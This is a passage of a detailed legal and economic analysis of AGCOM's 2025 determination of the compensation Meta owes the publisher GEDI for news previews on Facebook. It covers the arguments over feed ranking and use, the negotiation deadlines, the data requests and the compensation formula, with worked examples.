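AGCOM's evidence about readers came mostly from surveys. In 2019, about a quarter of Italians said they used Facebook for news. In 2024, 19.8% looked for news online through social networks and 7.6% through newspapers' own websites, and about half of social network users said they learned of news there first. The monthly audience of general news sites and apps had stayed at around 38 million since 2020, and the largest Italian publishers received no more than 5% of their web traffic from Facebook. AGCOM inferred that many people get the news they need on the platform and don't go on to the publishers' sites.

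The surveys show that Italians come across news on social networks, but not that they skip the articles, since somebody who clicks on a preview is also using Facebook for news. The 5% figure does not show this either. Facebook's share of a newspaper's traffic may be low simply because Facebook shows little news. Click rates on GEDI's previews would have been better evidence, but AGCOM did not rely on them here.

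Meta had submitted contrary evidence, a 2023 report it had commissioned from the economist Jeffrey Eisenach. According to AGCOM's summary, Eisenach found that Facebook earns less advertising revenue from the feed when it shows previews, because they encourage people to leave for other websites. If that is right, previews often send readers to the article instead of replacing it. Meta had an obvious interest in this finding, but it is more direct evidence on whether previews replace articles than a survey of news habits is.

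AGCOM also reached a conclusion about previews in general, although it had said that the Italian test requires a case-by-case assessment. A preview that gives a football score may well replace the match report, but a preview of a long interview probably does not replace the interview. AGCOM could not have checked every post that GEDI's titles published in a year, but it could have examined a sample.

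The test may also influence how publishers write their previews, since they can choose the text. A newspaper that puts the whole story into the description strengthens its claim to payment but may lose visits to its site.

### Meta's argument that others use the articles

Meta mainly argued that the people who post the articles are the ones who use them. It said that users and publishers decide what to publish and how widely it spreads, and that Facebook provides the infrastructure.

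Meta relied on *YouTube and Cyando*, a 2021 judgment on when video and file-sharing platforms are responsible for works that users upload illegally. The Court of Justice held that a platform communicates such works to the public only if it contributes more deliberately than by merely hosting them, for example by failing to remove a specific upload it knows to be illegal. Meta argued that a service that automatically indexes posts, lets people search them and recommends them based on each user's preferences has no concrete knowledge of their content, and so does not communicate them intentionally.

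Meta also cited *Svensson*, a 2014 judgment about a website that linked to newspaper articles. The Court held that a link to an article already freely available online does not communicate it to a "new public", meaning people the rightholder did not have in mind when it first published the work. Meta cited the judgment for plain links on Instagram and applied the same idea to the posts that newspapers publish on Facebook, which it said reach the same public as the newspapers' websites.

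Meta also argued that newspapers freely choose to publish these first-party posts and keep control of them. It added that the newspapers have already given Meta a licence by accepting Facebook's terms and conditions.

If Meta is right, it would owe very little, because compensation would be due only for third-party posts whose preview is longer than a very short extract. According to AGCOM, Meta estimated that third-party posts account for about 10% of the news links on Facebook. Meta's evidence also presents the 10% as a share of views, which is a different quantity because one popular post can attract more views than hundreds of others. AGCOM could not reconstruct how Meta had arrived at its figures.

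### AGCOM's answer, and the treatment of publishers' own posts

AGCOM replied that Meta does more than store what others upload. Meta's ranking systems select the posts in each user's Facebook feed by predicting which ones that person is likely to find relevant. They use signals such as how many interactions a post has received, how long people spend on it and how often the user has seen posts of the same type in the last hour. Publishers and users can change some settings, but only Meta designs the models and can alter them. AGCOM concluded that Meta therefore "reuses" the articles, even though the systems run automatically.

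On the facts, this is a convincing reply to Meta's claim that users alone decide how far a post spreads. Two users who follow the same newspaper may see different articles from it because of choices Meta's engineers made.

The reply also allowed AGCOM to treat a single post in two ways. If *La Repubblica* publishes an article on its Facebook page, AGCOM excludes the upload from compensation because the newspaper posted it voluntarily, as its 2023 regulation had already done. When Facebook then places the post in readers' feeds, AGCOM regards that as a new use by Meta and counts the post as third-party content for that use.

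| What appears | Meta's position | AGCOM's position |
|---|---|---|
| A bare link | Nothing owed | Nothing owed |
| A publisher's post on its own Facebook page | Nothing owed | Nothing owed |
| The same post in a reader's feed | Nothing owed | Compensation due |
| A reader's post with a link preview | Compensation due only if the preview is more than a very short extract | Compensation due unless an exemption applies |
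| A publisher's post on Instagram | Nothing owed | Possible in principle, but not established for GEDI |

The exclusion of first-party posts has little effect if it stops applying as soon as a post enters the feed. A newspaper publishes on Facebook largely so that its followers will see its posts in their feeds, since few people are likely to visit its page every day. AGCOM could have distinguished followers, whom the newspaper meant to reach, from other users to whom Facebook recommends the post, but it did not. The argument that Meta has found a new audience is much stronger for these other users.

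A reader who shares an article for private purposes needs no permission, but AGCOM held that this exemption does not cover Meta, which makes its own use of the post. Elsewhere in the determination, AGCOM lists private and non-commercial use by individuals among the reasons for excluding a reader's post. Taken literally, that would exclude almost everything ordinary people share. The first position fits the rest of AGCOM's reasoning better.

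AGCOM had no reliable data on readers' posts, so it cautiously assumed that they contained only exempt material and based its calculation entirely on publishers' own posts that Facebook had redistributed. Meta, by contrast, had offered to pay only for readers' posts.

### Why AGCOM left out Instagram

GEDI also claimed compensation for Instagram. Meta replied that Instagram does not build link previews. Its posts are photographs and videos. Users have been able to add links to temporary "Stories" since October 2021, but these links appear as plain text.

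AGCOM accepted that the plain links were exempt, and it excluded reels (short videos) because they are not written work. But it did not accept that Instagram was entirely outside the law, because a publisher's ordinary posts there could count as press publications. GEDI's claim failed because most of its Instagram posts were an image or video with a short text, and AGCOM could not determine how many were mainly written. Another publisher might succeed if, for example, it regularly posted its articles as pages of text.

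AGCOM may have been too strict with GEDI here. It had already accepted GEDI's newspapers as press publications, and the definition expressly allows these to include photographs. A photograph from *La Repubblica* is arguably part of a press publication wherever it appears. But the definition also refers to a single item within a periodical, which gives AGCOM some basis for examining each post separately. The question matters to publishers because, according to AGCOM, news on Instagram is less plentiful than on Facebook but attracts more engagement on average.

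### Whether ranking counts as use

Under the Court of Justice's ruling, Meta owes payment only if it uses a press publication in a way that Article 15 covers. The Next Web quotes the Court as saying that the payment is for permission "to reproduce those publications or to make them available to the public". AGCOM and GEDI both stressed that interesting posts keep people on Facebook and help it to sell advertising. That helps to show what the articles are worth to Meta, but Meta doesn't owe payment for this benefit unless it also copies the articles or makes them available to the public.

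AGCOM's legal argument is weaker than its account of how the feed works. It cited case law under which making a work available requires either a new public or a technical method different from the one used before. It then observed that Facebook has a large number of users. Their number shows that there is a public, but not that it is new, because anyone who can see a free article on Facebook could also have read it on the newspaper's website.

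AGCOM did not properly deal with *YouTube and Cyando* either, citing it only for the general point that courts must weigh several criteria together. YouTube also recommends videos, so a publisher has to explain why Facebook's recommendations make a legal difference when YouTube's did not. The best explanation is probably that the 2021 judgment was about illegal uploads. It made sense there to ask what the platform knew, because a platform that knows of an illegal upload can remove it. Nobody thinks Meta should have removed GEDI's posts, and a test based on knowledge of illegality would leave Article 15 with almost no role on social networks.

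Rosati sees an obvious parallel between the two situations and treats the question as open. She also points to Article 17 of the same directive, under which a large content-sharing platform itself communicates protected works to the public when it gives access to what users have uploaded. Article 15 contains no such statement, so Meta can argue that the EU legislature knew how to make a platform responsible for other people's uploads and chose not to do so for news.

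Publishers may have a stronger argument based on the previews than on the ranking. Article 15 also covers reproduction, and Facebook's software copies a headline, a picture and a description whenever it builds a preview. Publishers don't have to show that a copy reached a new public, and *Svensson* concerned links rather than copies. Meta has conceded that a preview can be an act of reproduction. This argument works well for articles that readers share, provided that the previews are more than very short extracts.

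It works less well for the posts on which AGCOM based its sum, because GEDI published those itself and presumably wanted the previews to appear. Meta can argue that GEDI consented. AGCOM responded that Meta had written its terms and conditions unilaterally, and that Article 15 would never apply to social networks if publishers gave up their compensation simply by accepting them. This is a serious worry, but the Court has since confirmed that publishers may grant permission for free, which Meta will say GEDI did. A court would then have to decide whether opening a Facebook page on standard terms is a real decision to license articles without payment. Britain's competition authority is investigating a similar concern, namely whether Meta's new terms leave publishers enough choice over the use of their content, according to Euronews' *Regno Unito indaga Meta su condizioni sfruttatrici per i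 media* (2026).

If an Italian court accepted Meta's arguments about publishers' own posts, AGCOM's sum for GEDI would have no basis. GEDI could still claim for articles that readers had shared, but it would need data on those posts, which AGCOM lacked. If the court accepted AGCOM's view of ranking, its decision would also affect other social networks that choose which news posts each user sees. A service that only showed people the latest posts from the newspapers they follow, in order of publication, would have a much better defence.

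## Opening negotiations and obtaining the platform's data

A publisher that wants payment must first send the platform a formal request to negotiate. The 2023 regulation, set out in AGCOM's *Allegato A alla delibera n. 3/23/CONS* (2023), requires the publisher to use certified email or another method that proves receipt, because the later deadlines run from it. Publishers from other EU countries can also use the procedure if they publish for an Italian audience. Publishing in Italian or earning revenue in Italy helps to show this.

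GEDI wrote to Meta on 6 June 2023 to ask for talks, list its web domains and request the data it needed to work out a price. Asking for the data at the start saves time, because the platform has 30 days to supply it.

A publisher can avoid arguments over what its claim covers by stating the web address, the publishing company and the years claimed for each title. Meta later complained that GEDI had given AGCOM two different lists of titles without specifying which one its offer covered, and had not identified the company behind each title. GEDI's first offer also covered only 2022. When it added a figure for 2021 a year later, Meta objected that the two sides had never negotiated over that year. AGCOM let the claim go ahead and accepted that a publisher may revise its list during the talks.

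The first letter does not have to name a price, but the publisher needs one when it applies to AGCOM. GEDI made its first offer in a letter that reached Meta on 28 August. According to AGCOM, an offer can rest on commercial arguments alone, and either side can change its offer later. But AGCOM eventually checks both offers against its own criteria, so it is unlikely to choose an offer that ignores them.

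### The deadlines

Once the 30 days for reaching a deal have passed, either side has 60 days to apply to AGCOM. AGCOM added the 60-day limit in its regulation to balance the complexity of the talks against the need for certainty about the compensation.

This leaves little time to bargain. If the platform takes all 30 days to send its data, the publisher has 60 days to study the figures, make an offer and wait for a reply. GEDI had less time because Meta sent it some of the data on 14 July, 38 days after the request. Meta received GEDI's offer only a week before GEDI applied to AGCOM on 4 September, the ninetieth day, and did not make its own offer until 29 September.

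Meta argued that the rush had made real negotiation impossible. It asked AGCOM to disregard Article 43-bis and close the case, or at least to pause it for 90 days. AGCOM answered that talks could continue alongside its procedure, and that the suspensions had already given the parties more than 90 extra days.

Lack of time does not seem to have been the main obstacle to a deal. The two companies jointly obtained a pause in November 2023, met before AGCOM on 29 October 2024 and then met again on their own. By mid-November 2024 they still had no deal because, according to AGCOM, their positions on decisive points were far apart. But Meta's complaint about the 60-day limit was fair, because the limit can push a publisher to apply before it has heard the platform's offer. AGCOM could lengthen the limit by amending its own regulation.

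It is less clear how hard a platform has to try to reach a deal. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) described the Italian law as requiring platforms to negotiate. Three years earlier, in a passage about press review firms, AGCOM had written that Article 43-bis created no such duty and was meant to encourage good-faith talks. The difference is small in practice, because a platform that negotiates does not have to agree, and the regulation sets no fine for refusing to negotiate. A platform that does not take part mainly risks leaving AGCOM with only the publisher's offer to consider.

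### Keeping the publisher visible

The ban on reducing a publisher's visibility in search results during the talks is easy to apply to a search engine. If a newspaper asks Google for payment and its articles then drop from the first page of results to the fifth, the newspaper has an obvious complaint.

Both the regulation and paragraph 90 of the judgment, as reproduced by FRA, mention only search results. Read literally, the duty covers what people find when they search Facebook for a newspaper's name or a topic, but not which posts Facebook puts in their feeds, where they mostly come across articles.

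Reducing a newspaper's visibility in the Facebook feed would probably do it more harm. The newspaper would lose readers, and its articles would get fewer views and interactions on Facebook. Views and interactions carry the most weight among AGCOM's criteria for the rate of compensation, so the platform could also make the articles look less valuable than they were.

A court might read "search results" broadly for this reason, but the argument is difficult because the legislature chose a narrow term and the duty limits the platform's freedom to conduct a business. A publisher whose posts disappear from the feed would probably do better to argue that the platform is negotiating in bad faith. Removing news from a platform completely raises separate problems.

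A fall in views would not prove a breach, because the platform may have changed its ranking system for everyone or there may have been less news that month. Before sending its request, a publisher could record how high its articles appear for a fixed set of searches. It could then repeat the searches during the talks and compare the results with those of similar newspapers that are not negotiating. If only its own articles have dropped, the publisher would have reason to ask the platform for an explanation.

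The publisher cannot see how the ranking works, but AGCOM can demand the main parameters of a service and carry out inspections. The regulation gives it these powers for determining compensation, so a platform might object if AGCOM used them only to investigate visibility. AGCOM could probably avoid this objection by asking for monthly views, which it needs to calculate compensation anyway. Even if it found a breach, it could fine the platform under the regulation only for withholding data.

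### What the platform has to disclose

A publisher can request the data needed to apply AGCOM's criteria, or authorise a collective management organisation, which handles rights for many holders, to request it on the publisher's behalf. Using such an organisation could help small newspapers that have nobody to analyse the figures. AGCOM can also request the data at any time.

The most important figure is the advertising revenue that the platform earns from the publisher's articles, but on a social network this figure may not exist. When it adopted the regulation, AGCOM recognised that advertisers on social networks pay to reach a certain kind of user, not to appear beside a certain article. Meta also argued that Facebook's business model does not allow it to put a value on a particular publisher's post.

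The platform must therefore estimate some of the data it has to disclose. AGCOM suggested that a platform in this position could start from its revenue from all news and divide it among publishers according to how much people view or use their articles. The platform must explain its method and, if the case reaches AGCOM, provide enough information for AGCOM to retrace and correct the calculation.

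AGCOM also wanted the figures for views and interactions to come from accredited third parties with verifiable methods. It regarded giving publishers continuous access to traffic data, without excessive burdens, as good practice for platforms. A publisher with this access could examine part of the evidence before opening talks.

Under AGCOM's regulation, a platform fined for withholding data cannot get the usual discount for paying early. The maximum fine is 1% of Italian turnover, which would be €5 million for a platform that earned €500 million a year in Italy. That may be a weak deterrent if the data would show that the platform owes publishers much more. However, AGCOM can also obtain the data by inspection.

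The regulation does not specify when an incomplete answer counts as a failure to answer. In 2023, Meta sent GEDI only some of what GEDI had requested, and GEDI had to ask for more in August. To fine a platform for an incomplete answer, AGCOM would presumably have to show that the missing items were necessary for the calculation, which is easier if the request explained why each one mattered.

Publishers have to produce figures too. In October 2023 AGCOM asked GEDI how much revenue it earned from visits that came through Meta's services, and for a sample of articles from each of its sites. The deadline was 14 November. AGCOM had to send a reminder in July 2024, and GEDI replied on 13 August. Meta was therefore not responsible for all of the delay in the case, although court orders and agreed pauses had interrupted the procedure in the meantime.

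### The request that failed and its replacement

The Next Web predicted in May 2026 that companies would go on arguing about what the duty to share data means in practice. Meta and AGCOM had already fought over this in 2024, when AGCOM sent Meta one request that the courts rejected and then a narrower one. AGCOM describes both in the GEDI determination:

| Subject | Request of 17 April 2024 | Request of 2 July 2024 |
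|---|---|---|
| Services | Meta's services in Italy and their business models | How the services work and their business model |
| Revenue | Total and advertising revenue from Italian users for each service, and revenue from advertisements in the Facebook and Instagram feeds | Advertising revenue connected with GEDI's articles |
| Amount of news | News content as a share of each service, and the shares that publishers and users posted | Nothing |
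| Views and interactions | Figures for GEDI and the main Italian publishers | Figures for GEDI, its share of the total for Italian publishers, and the other publishers' shares, without names if necessary |
| Investment | Recent spending on technology that benefits news, as a share of Meta's costs | The same kind of spending, as a share of Meta's costs |
| Other deals | Details of contracts with Italian and other European publishers | Nothing |
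| Standards | Codes of conduct that Meta follows | Codes of conduct that Meta follows |
| Meta's offer | An explanation of the method | Explanations needed to check the offer against AGCOM's criteria |
| Years | Mostly 2021 and 2022 | 2022, but 2021 to 2023 for investment |

Meta challenged the April data request on 30 April, along with AGCOM's decisions to resume the procedure and not to suspend it again. On 16 May the Lazio court refused to suspend any of them. Meta appealed, and on 21 June the Council of State suspended only the data request. The procedure could continue, but Meta did not have to answer the request.

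In the determination, AGCOM does not give the Council of State's reasons but mentions that it rewrote the request to take account of the Council's criticisms. The Lazio court annulled the April request on 24 October 2024, finding that the request went beyond the purpose of the procedure and was not strictly relevant to the criteria in Article 4 of the regulation.

This objection is easy to understand for some of the items. AGCOM was handling one publisher's claim, yet it had asked for Meta's total revenue from Italian users. It had also asked about Meta's contracts with other publishers, which would have shown what Meta pays them, but the price of other deals is not one of the criteria in Article 4.

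The new request followed the criteria much more closely and cited the pages on which AGCOM had explained some of them. Meta answered it in August, so the annulment in October had little effect on the GEDI case and mattered more as a guide to what AGCOM can ask of other platforms.

But narrowing the request made it harder for AGCOM to check Meta's calculations. Suppose, with invented figures, that Facebook's feed earns €1 billion a year in Italy, that news accounts for 3% of it, and that one publisher attracts 20% of the views of news. The publisher's articles would then account for €6 million. AGCOM can check that result if it has all three figures, but has to take much more on trust if Meta supplies only the €6 million.

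AGCOM could probably still ask for some of the broader figures if it explained why it needed them. If Meta estimates its revenue from GEDI's articles starting from the whole feed's revenue, the feed figure is relevant because nobody can verify the estimate without it. The April request also covered how much of the news on Facebook came from users, which might have given AGCOM the data on readers' posts that it later lacked. The July request did not cover this.

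Meta challenged the second request as well, although it had answered it, and notified the challenge on 4 November 2024. The outcome is unclear. AGCOM recorded no decision on the challenge in July 2025, and Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's report on the Lazio court's judgment of October 2026 covers only the regulation. That judgment does not necessarily settle the challenge, because AGCOM can make an excessive request under a valid regulation, as it did in April 2024. AGCOM issued its determination while the challenge was pending.

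### Confidentiality

Meta regarded the information it supplied as highly confidential. It signed a mutual non-disclosure agreement with GEDI on 13 July 2023, the day before it sent its first data. Once the case was before AGCOM, Meta asked the regulator to sign such an agreement too and to order GEDI to do the same. It also wanted to be told if outsiders asked to see the documents. In October 2024 it asked AGCOM to keep the eventual sum secret and to forbid GEDI from disclosing it.

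AGCOM replied that non-disclosure agreements are a private matter for the companies. It suggested that the companies extend their 2023 agreement to cover its procedure, but they did not. It also pointed out that publishers already have a duty of confidentiality under the regulation, and that its own staff must follow the rules on access to official documents. Only the official in charge and the head of the department held the parties' information.

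AGCOM was right not to make the procedure depend on a private contract, because Meta could have delayed it by arguing over the terms. But Meta had reason to want a contract, which could set out what happens if a publisher leaks its data. Newspapers compete with Facebook for advertising, and the regulation's fine for withholding data does not apply to leaks by publishers.

In September 2024 GEDI and Meta reached a stalemate over access to each other's documents. GEDI would let Meta see its documents only if it could see all of Meta's, and Meta would agree to this only if GEDI signed a confidentiality agreement. On 16 October, sixteen months after GEDI had first asked for talks, AGCOM revised its decision on access so that each side could see the other's essential information before their meeting on 29 October.

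### Bargaining without the figures

GEDI was still estimating Meta's revenue from public sources in August 2024. It started with Meta's worldwide advertising revenue, about $113.6 billion in 2022, and estimated the European part from the company's accounts. For Italy, it multiplied Meta's average worldwide revenue per user by an estimate of the number of Italian users. It then assumed that 16% of this revenue came from news, and calculated its own portion based on its share of page views on Italian news sites.

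The 16% was a particularly weak point. It came from a 2019 study by the News Media Alliance, a publishers' association, of how often people clicked on news in Google's search results. Meta objected that the study was old and about a different kind of service. According to the report Meta commissioned from Eisenach, posts with news links made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. If both sides applied their percentages to the same Italian revenue, GEDI's figure would be more than five times as high as Meta's.

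A publisher that has to rely on such estimates may overestimate the revenue and turn down a generous offer, or underestimate it and accept a poor one. The platform can compare the publisher's demand with its own data before replying.

Better data would have narrowed this gap, but probably not enough for a deal. Meta still denied owing anything for newspapers' own posts, so the two companies could still have disagreed about which figures to count even if GEDI had received all the ones it asked for.

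## Calculating the compensation

AGCOM starts from what a platform earns from a publisher's articles, subtracts what the publisher earns from the visits that the platform sends to its site, and gives the publisher a percentage of the difference. Article 4 of the 2023 regulation contains the formula:

compensation = (P − R) × rate

The platform owes the publisher a percentage, up to 70%, of the advertising revenue it earns from the publisher's articles, after subtracting the publisher's revenue from referral traffic. For example, if a platform earned €10 million from a newspaper's articles, the newspaper earned €2 million from visits that the platform sent, and the rate was 50%, the platform would owe half of €8 million, or €4 million. If the publisher's referral revenue is larger than the platform's advertising revenue, the platform owes nothing.

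The regulation ranks the criteria for the rate but does not give their weights. AGCOM published the weights on 30 July 2024 in a methodological note, the *Nota metodologica per la determinazione dell'equo compenso ex art. 43-bis LDA*. GEDI and Meta had exchanged their first offers ten months earlier, without knowing how much each criterion would count. Meta went to court in November 2024 to have the note annulled. AGCOM recorded no ruling on that challenge when it decided the GEDI case in July 2025.

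### What counts as revenue

On the publisher's side, only advertising revenue counts. According to AGCOM, a publisher can multiply its website's advertising revenue by the share of visits that come from the platform. If a newspaper's site earns €20 million from advertising and 5% of its visits come from Facebook, R starts at €1 million. The publisher then excludes visits that came from material outside the scheme, such as bare links and articles that are no longer protected, and deducts any commission it pays the platform for selling its advertising space.

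AGCOM leaves out subscriptions that readers buy after following a link. Publishers cannot easily trace them, and AGCOM believes they make up a small part of publishers' online revenue. The omission favours newspapers with paywalls, for which a visitor may be worth more as a potential subscriber than as a viewer of advertisements.

A bigger omission favours platforms, because AGCOM counted only direct advertising revenue. News also attracts users, and their behaviour gives the platform data it can use to improve its services and target its advertising. GEDI wanted these benefits included and suggested that experts could estimate them. AGCOM agreed that they exist but left them out because it thought that measuring them would be too costly and would lead to more lawsuits. It had also found no robust method in academic work on the value of data. This is a sensible choice for a procedure with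 a 60-day deadline, although it probably leaves out much of what news is worth to a social network. In its own note, AGCOM attributes a good part of the benefit to data and to the way a larger network attracts still more users.

The deduction for referral traffic also gives platforms a financial incentive to send readers to publishers' sites. In *Delibera n. 278/24/CONS* (2024), which determined what Microsoft owed GEDI for the search engine Bing, AGCOM explained that it did not want to give platforms a reason to favour traffic on their own services. At a rate of 62%, every extra euro a publisher earns from the platform's visitors lowers the compensation the platform owes by 62 cents.

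The platform's revenue is much harder to establish. A search engine sells advertisements linked to search terms, so it can start with the results pages where a publisher's articles appeared. A social network has to start from its total revenue and estimate how much comes from news, then how much of that comes from material covered by the law, and finally how much of that is attributable to the publisher. Each step multiplies the revenue by another estimated percentage, so disagreements over the percentages compound.

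### How AGCOM sets the rate

Article 4 lists seven criteria in decreasing order of importance. In the note, AGCOM sets a maximum number of percentage points for each, and the publisher's points add up to 70. The table shows them with the points AGCOM gave GEDI in its claim against Meta.

| Criterion | Maximum | How the points vary | GEDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views and interactions on the platform | +20 | 20 for at least 1.5% of the total for all publishers; 10 or fewer for less than 0.1% | +20 |
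| The publisher's online audience | +17 | 17 for at least 15 million monthly users; 13 for fewer than 5 million | +17 |
| Number of journalists | +14 | 14 for more than 100; 10 for five or fewer | +14 |
| The publisher's investment in technology | +10 | 10 for annual growth of 50% or more; 0 for no growth | +5 |
| The platform's investment in technology for news | −7 | 7 off for very high growth; 1 off for low growth | 0 |
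| Codes of conduct and fact-checking standards | +6 | Up to 6 for the publisher, less a discount if the platform follows such codes too | +3 |
| Age of the publisher's oldest title | +3 | 3 if founded before Italian unification; 1 if founded since 2000 | +3 |
| Rate | 70% | | 62% |

AGCOM put views and interactions first because they measure how intensively the platform uses the publisher's work, which is what copyright protects. The other criteria have more to do with media policy. The points for journalists, for example, reward professional reporting and reflect the publisher's duty to pass on part of the money to the authors.

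Small publishers get high rates relative to their size. A hypothetical news site founded in 2010, with four journalists, almost no presence on Facebook and no growth in investment, would still get 13 points for its audience, 10 for its journalists and 1 for its age. Its rate would be 24% before any points for codes of conduct or any discount for the platform. GEDI had 26.4 million monthly users in 2022, more than a hundred journalists and a rate of 62%. It is hundreds of times larger than the hypothetical site, but its rate is less than three times as high. Most of the difference in their compensation would come from P, although a publisher's popularity on the platform normally raises both P and the rate.

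AGCOM improvised somewhat in awarding some of GEDI's points. Meta refused to supply other publishers' figures, even without names, so AGCOM could not work out GEDI's share of views. It instead used data from the measurement company Comscore on how many people visited newspapers' Facebook pages, and *La Repubblica* was in the top group. AGCOM also counted all of GEDI's journalists, including those who write for print, although the criterion refers to journalists who produce articles for online distribution. GEDI got 3 points for age because of the *Gazzetta di Mantova*, founded in 1664, which it sold in 2023. *La Stampa*, founded in 1867, would have earned it only 2.5.

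Meta said it had made no investments to help distribute news, so it got no discount for them. It got 3 points off for signing the EU's codes on disinformation and working with fact-checkers. AGCOM called this the maximum discount, but the note allows up to 1.5 points in either direction on each of four tests, which could mean a maximum of 6. On that reading, GEDI's rate would have been 59%.

### GEDI's estimate

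GEDI asked for the full 70%, arguing that it is one of Italy's largest publishing groups. It started with the revenue in Meta's published accounts, estimated the Italian part from the number of Italian users, and took 16% of that as revenue from news. In its first offer, it claimed 29% of the news revenue, in line with its share of page views on Italian news sites.

AGCOM found a problem at almost every step:

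- Meta's accounts do not separate Facebook from its other services, and the figure for Europe includes Russia and Turkey.
- The number of users is a weak guide to advertising revenue.
- The 16% came from a study of Google in the United States.
- GEDI's share of the whole online news market may differ from its share of the news on Facebook.

The last two objections are the most serious. People often use search engines to look for news, while on Facebook they mostly come across it among posts from friends and groups. And a newspaper with a large website may have a small following on Facebook, or the other way round.

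AGCOM was less fair to GEDI on the rate. It complained that GEDI had not explained how much each criterion contributed to the 70%, but AGCOM did not publish the weights until two weeks before GEDI submitted its revised calculation in August 2024. AGCOM also faulted GEDI for ignoring referral traffic. GEDI had ignored it in the first offer but deducted it in the revised calculation.

AGCOM blacked out the sum that GEDI wanted, but it later put Meta's Italian advertising revenue for 2022 at €1,471 million, which allows a rough estimate. Applying GEDI's original percentages to that figure gives €68 million of revenue from GEDI's articles and a payment of about €48 million for one year, before any deduction for referral traffic. GEDI's actual demand was different because it used its own estimate of Meta's revenue.

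### Meta's case

Meta relied on *Meta and the News*, a study Eisenach wrote for NERA Economic Consulting. The study is the source of the earlier figures that news links make up under 3% of the feed and that 90% of the views of those links come from publishers' own posts. According to AGCOM's summary, Eisenach also found that publishers gain visitors and audience growth worth 1% to 1.5% of their revenue.

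Meta also argued that advertising revenue does not rise in proportion to views, so GEDI could not claim a share of revenue equal to its share of views. It wanted the rate to be as low as possible, and certainly below 10%.

AGCOM's weights cannot produce a rate that low. Even the weakest publisher starts with 24 points, as the small news site example shows. Deducting the full 7 points for a platform's investment and 3 for codes of conduct would leave a rate of 14%. Meta may think the weights are wrong, and it has challenged the note, but as long as AGCOM applies them, Meta would need to win its argument on the revenue figure.

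The NERA figures also have weaknesses. They are worldwide, they come from Meta's internal estimates, and AGCOM had no details of how Meta produced them. The 3% is still more relevant than GEDI's 16%, because it at least describes Facebook.

Meta made GEDI an offer in dollars per year, but AGCOM redacted that sum too. AGCOM rejected the offer because it could not retrace the calculation, partly because it lacked the feed revenue figures Meta had used. Meta had also left out several of the statutory criteria, including the number of journalists and the age of the publisher. AGCOM thought Meta rewarded only the publishers whose posts attract the most engagement. Social networks do tend to value content that way, but the Italian legislature chose to reward other things as well.

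### An invented example

Suppose a platform earns €1 billion from advertising in Italy and a publisher earns €1 million from visits the platform sends it. These amounts are invented, but the percentages come from the two sides' arguments. The publisher has 29% of the news market in every case, which keeps the comparison simple.

With GEDI's figures, news accounts for 16% of the revenue. The publisher's articles therefore earn the platform €1,000 million × 16% × 29% = €46.4 million. After the €1 million deduction and at a rate of 70%, the platform owes about €31.8 million.

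With Meta's figures, news accounts for 3%, and only the 10% of views that come from other people's posts are counted. The articles earn the platform €1,000 million × 3% × 10% × 29% = €0.87 million. This is less than the €1 million of referral revenue, so nothing is due.

Mixing the two sets of figures shows which disagreements matter most:

| Assumptions | P | P − R | Rate | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
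| GEDI's figures | €46.4m | €45.4m | 70% | €31.8m |
| GEDI's figures with the rate AGCOM chose | €46.4m | €45.4m | 62% | €28.1m |
| 3% news, all posts count | €8.7m | €7.7m | 62% | €4.8m |
| 16% news, only other people's posts count | €4.64m | €3.64m | 62% | €2.3m |
| Meta's figures | €0.87m | Below zero | Under 10% | Nothing |

Leaving out publishers' own posts reduces P to a tenth of its value, a larger effect than any other change in the table. The dispute over who uses those posts is therefore worth more money than the dispute over how much of Facebook is news. By comparison, moving from GEDI's rate to AGCOM's makes little difference.

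Meta's result also depends on deducting all the referral revenue, which would favour Meta. If a publisher's own posts do not count towards P, the visits they bring should not count towards R either, and AGCOM tells publishers in the note to leave them out. Suppose nine-tenths of the visits came from the publisher's own posts. R would then be €0.1 million, and €0.77 million would remain. At 62% the platform would owe about €480,000. At Meta's preferred rate it would owe less than €77,000, so a publisher might be owed something even on Meta's assumptions.

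### AGCOM's own calculation

Having rejected both offers, AGCOM calculated the sum itself for 2022:

1. It took Meta's advertising revenue in Italy, €1,471.36 million, from its annual valuation of the Italian communications market.
2. It estimated Facebook's part of this from the time that people spent on Facebook and on Instagram.
3. It estimated how much of Facebook's revenue came from news, using the share of Facebook time that people spent on news.
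4. It multiplied the result by the percentage of posts that came from publishers.
5. It multiplied this by GEDI's share of all the posts that publishers in Italy put on Facebook.
6. It subtracted GEDI's revenue from referral traffic.
7. It applied the rate of 62%.

Readers of the published version of the determination can see only the starting figure and the rate. AGCOM blacked out every percentage from the second step to the fifth, GEDI's referral revenue, and the final sum in both euros and dollars. Readers can still examine the method, but they cannot tell whether Meta owes GEDI a few hundred thousand euros or several million.

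The estimate of time spent on news is the most doubtful part. AGCOM had no direct measurement, so it multiplied the average time Italians spend on online news by the percentage of online news readers who use Facebook for news, then divided the result by the average time people spend on Facebook.

Suppose that people spend 15 minutes a day on online news, that 40% of them use Facebook for news, and that the average user spends 30 minutes on Facebook. The formula gives 15 × 40% ÷ 30 = 20%. But AGCOM's formula attributes all of the news reading by people who use Facebook for news to Facebook, even though they may also read news on newspapers' websites. If they did half of their news reading elsewhere, the correct answer would be 10%, and the publisher's revenue figure would fall by half.

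AGCOM described its estimate as cautious because advertising revenue depends on other things besides time, but those things could just as well reduce the revenue from news. For example, an advertiser may prefer to appear among holiday photographs rather than reports of a war.

The fourth step is hard to follow. AGCOM needed to identify which news posts qualify for compensation, and it refused to use Meta's figures because they measured views. It wanted the number of posts, arguing that it had already accounted for their effect on advertising when it measured time. But if revenue depends on people's attention, views are a better way to divide it than a count of posts, because a single popular article can earn the platform more than a hundred that nobody notices.

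AGCOM also describes the percentage it used as publishers' share of "total content". If that means all the news on Facebook, the step makes sense. If it means everything on Facebook, including personal posts and second-hand listings, AGCOM reduced the revenue to the news portion twice, and GEDI received far too little. The first meaning is more likely, because AGCOM still had a positive sum left after deducting the referral revenue.

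AGCOM would have preferred to base GEDI's own share on audience figures, but the ones it had were not comparable. GEDI supplied followers, interactions and numbers of posts for its own titles, but no total for other publishers. Meta supplied a total for followers in 2023, and clicks in 2022 on links that other people had posted. AGCOM therefore counted posts here as well, using Comscore's data. This favours publishers that post often, which a group with dozens of titles can easily do. If AGCOM keeps this method, a publisher could increase its claim by posting more.

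AGCOM counted GEDI's own posts once Facebook had placed them in people's feeds. To be consistent, it should also have deducted what GEDI earned from visits through those posts. GEDI supplied the figure for referral revenue, and AGCOM does not explain whether that figure included revenue from these visits. If GEDI left it out because the posts were its own, Meta would be paying for the posts without any credit for the readers they brought.

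### How much of Facebook's revenue comes from news

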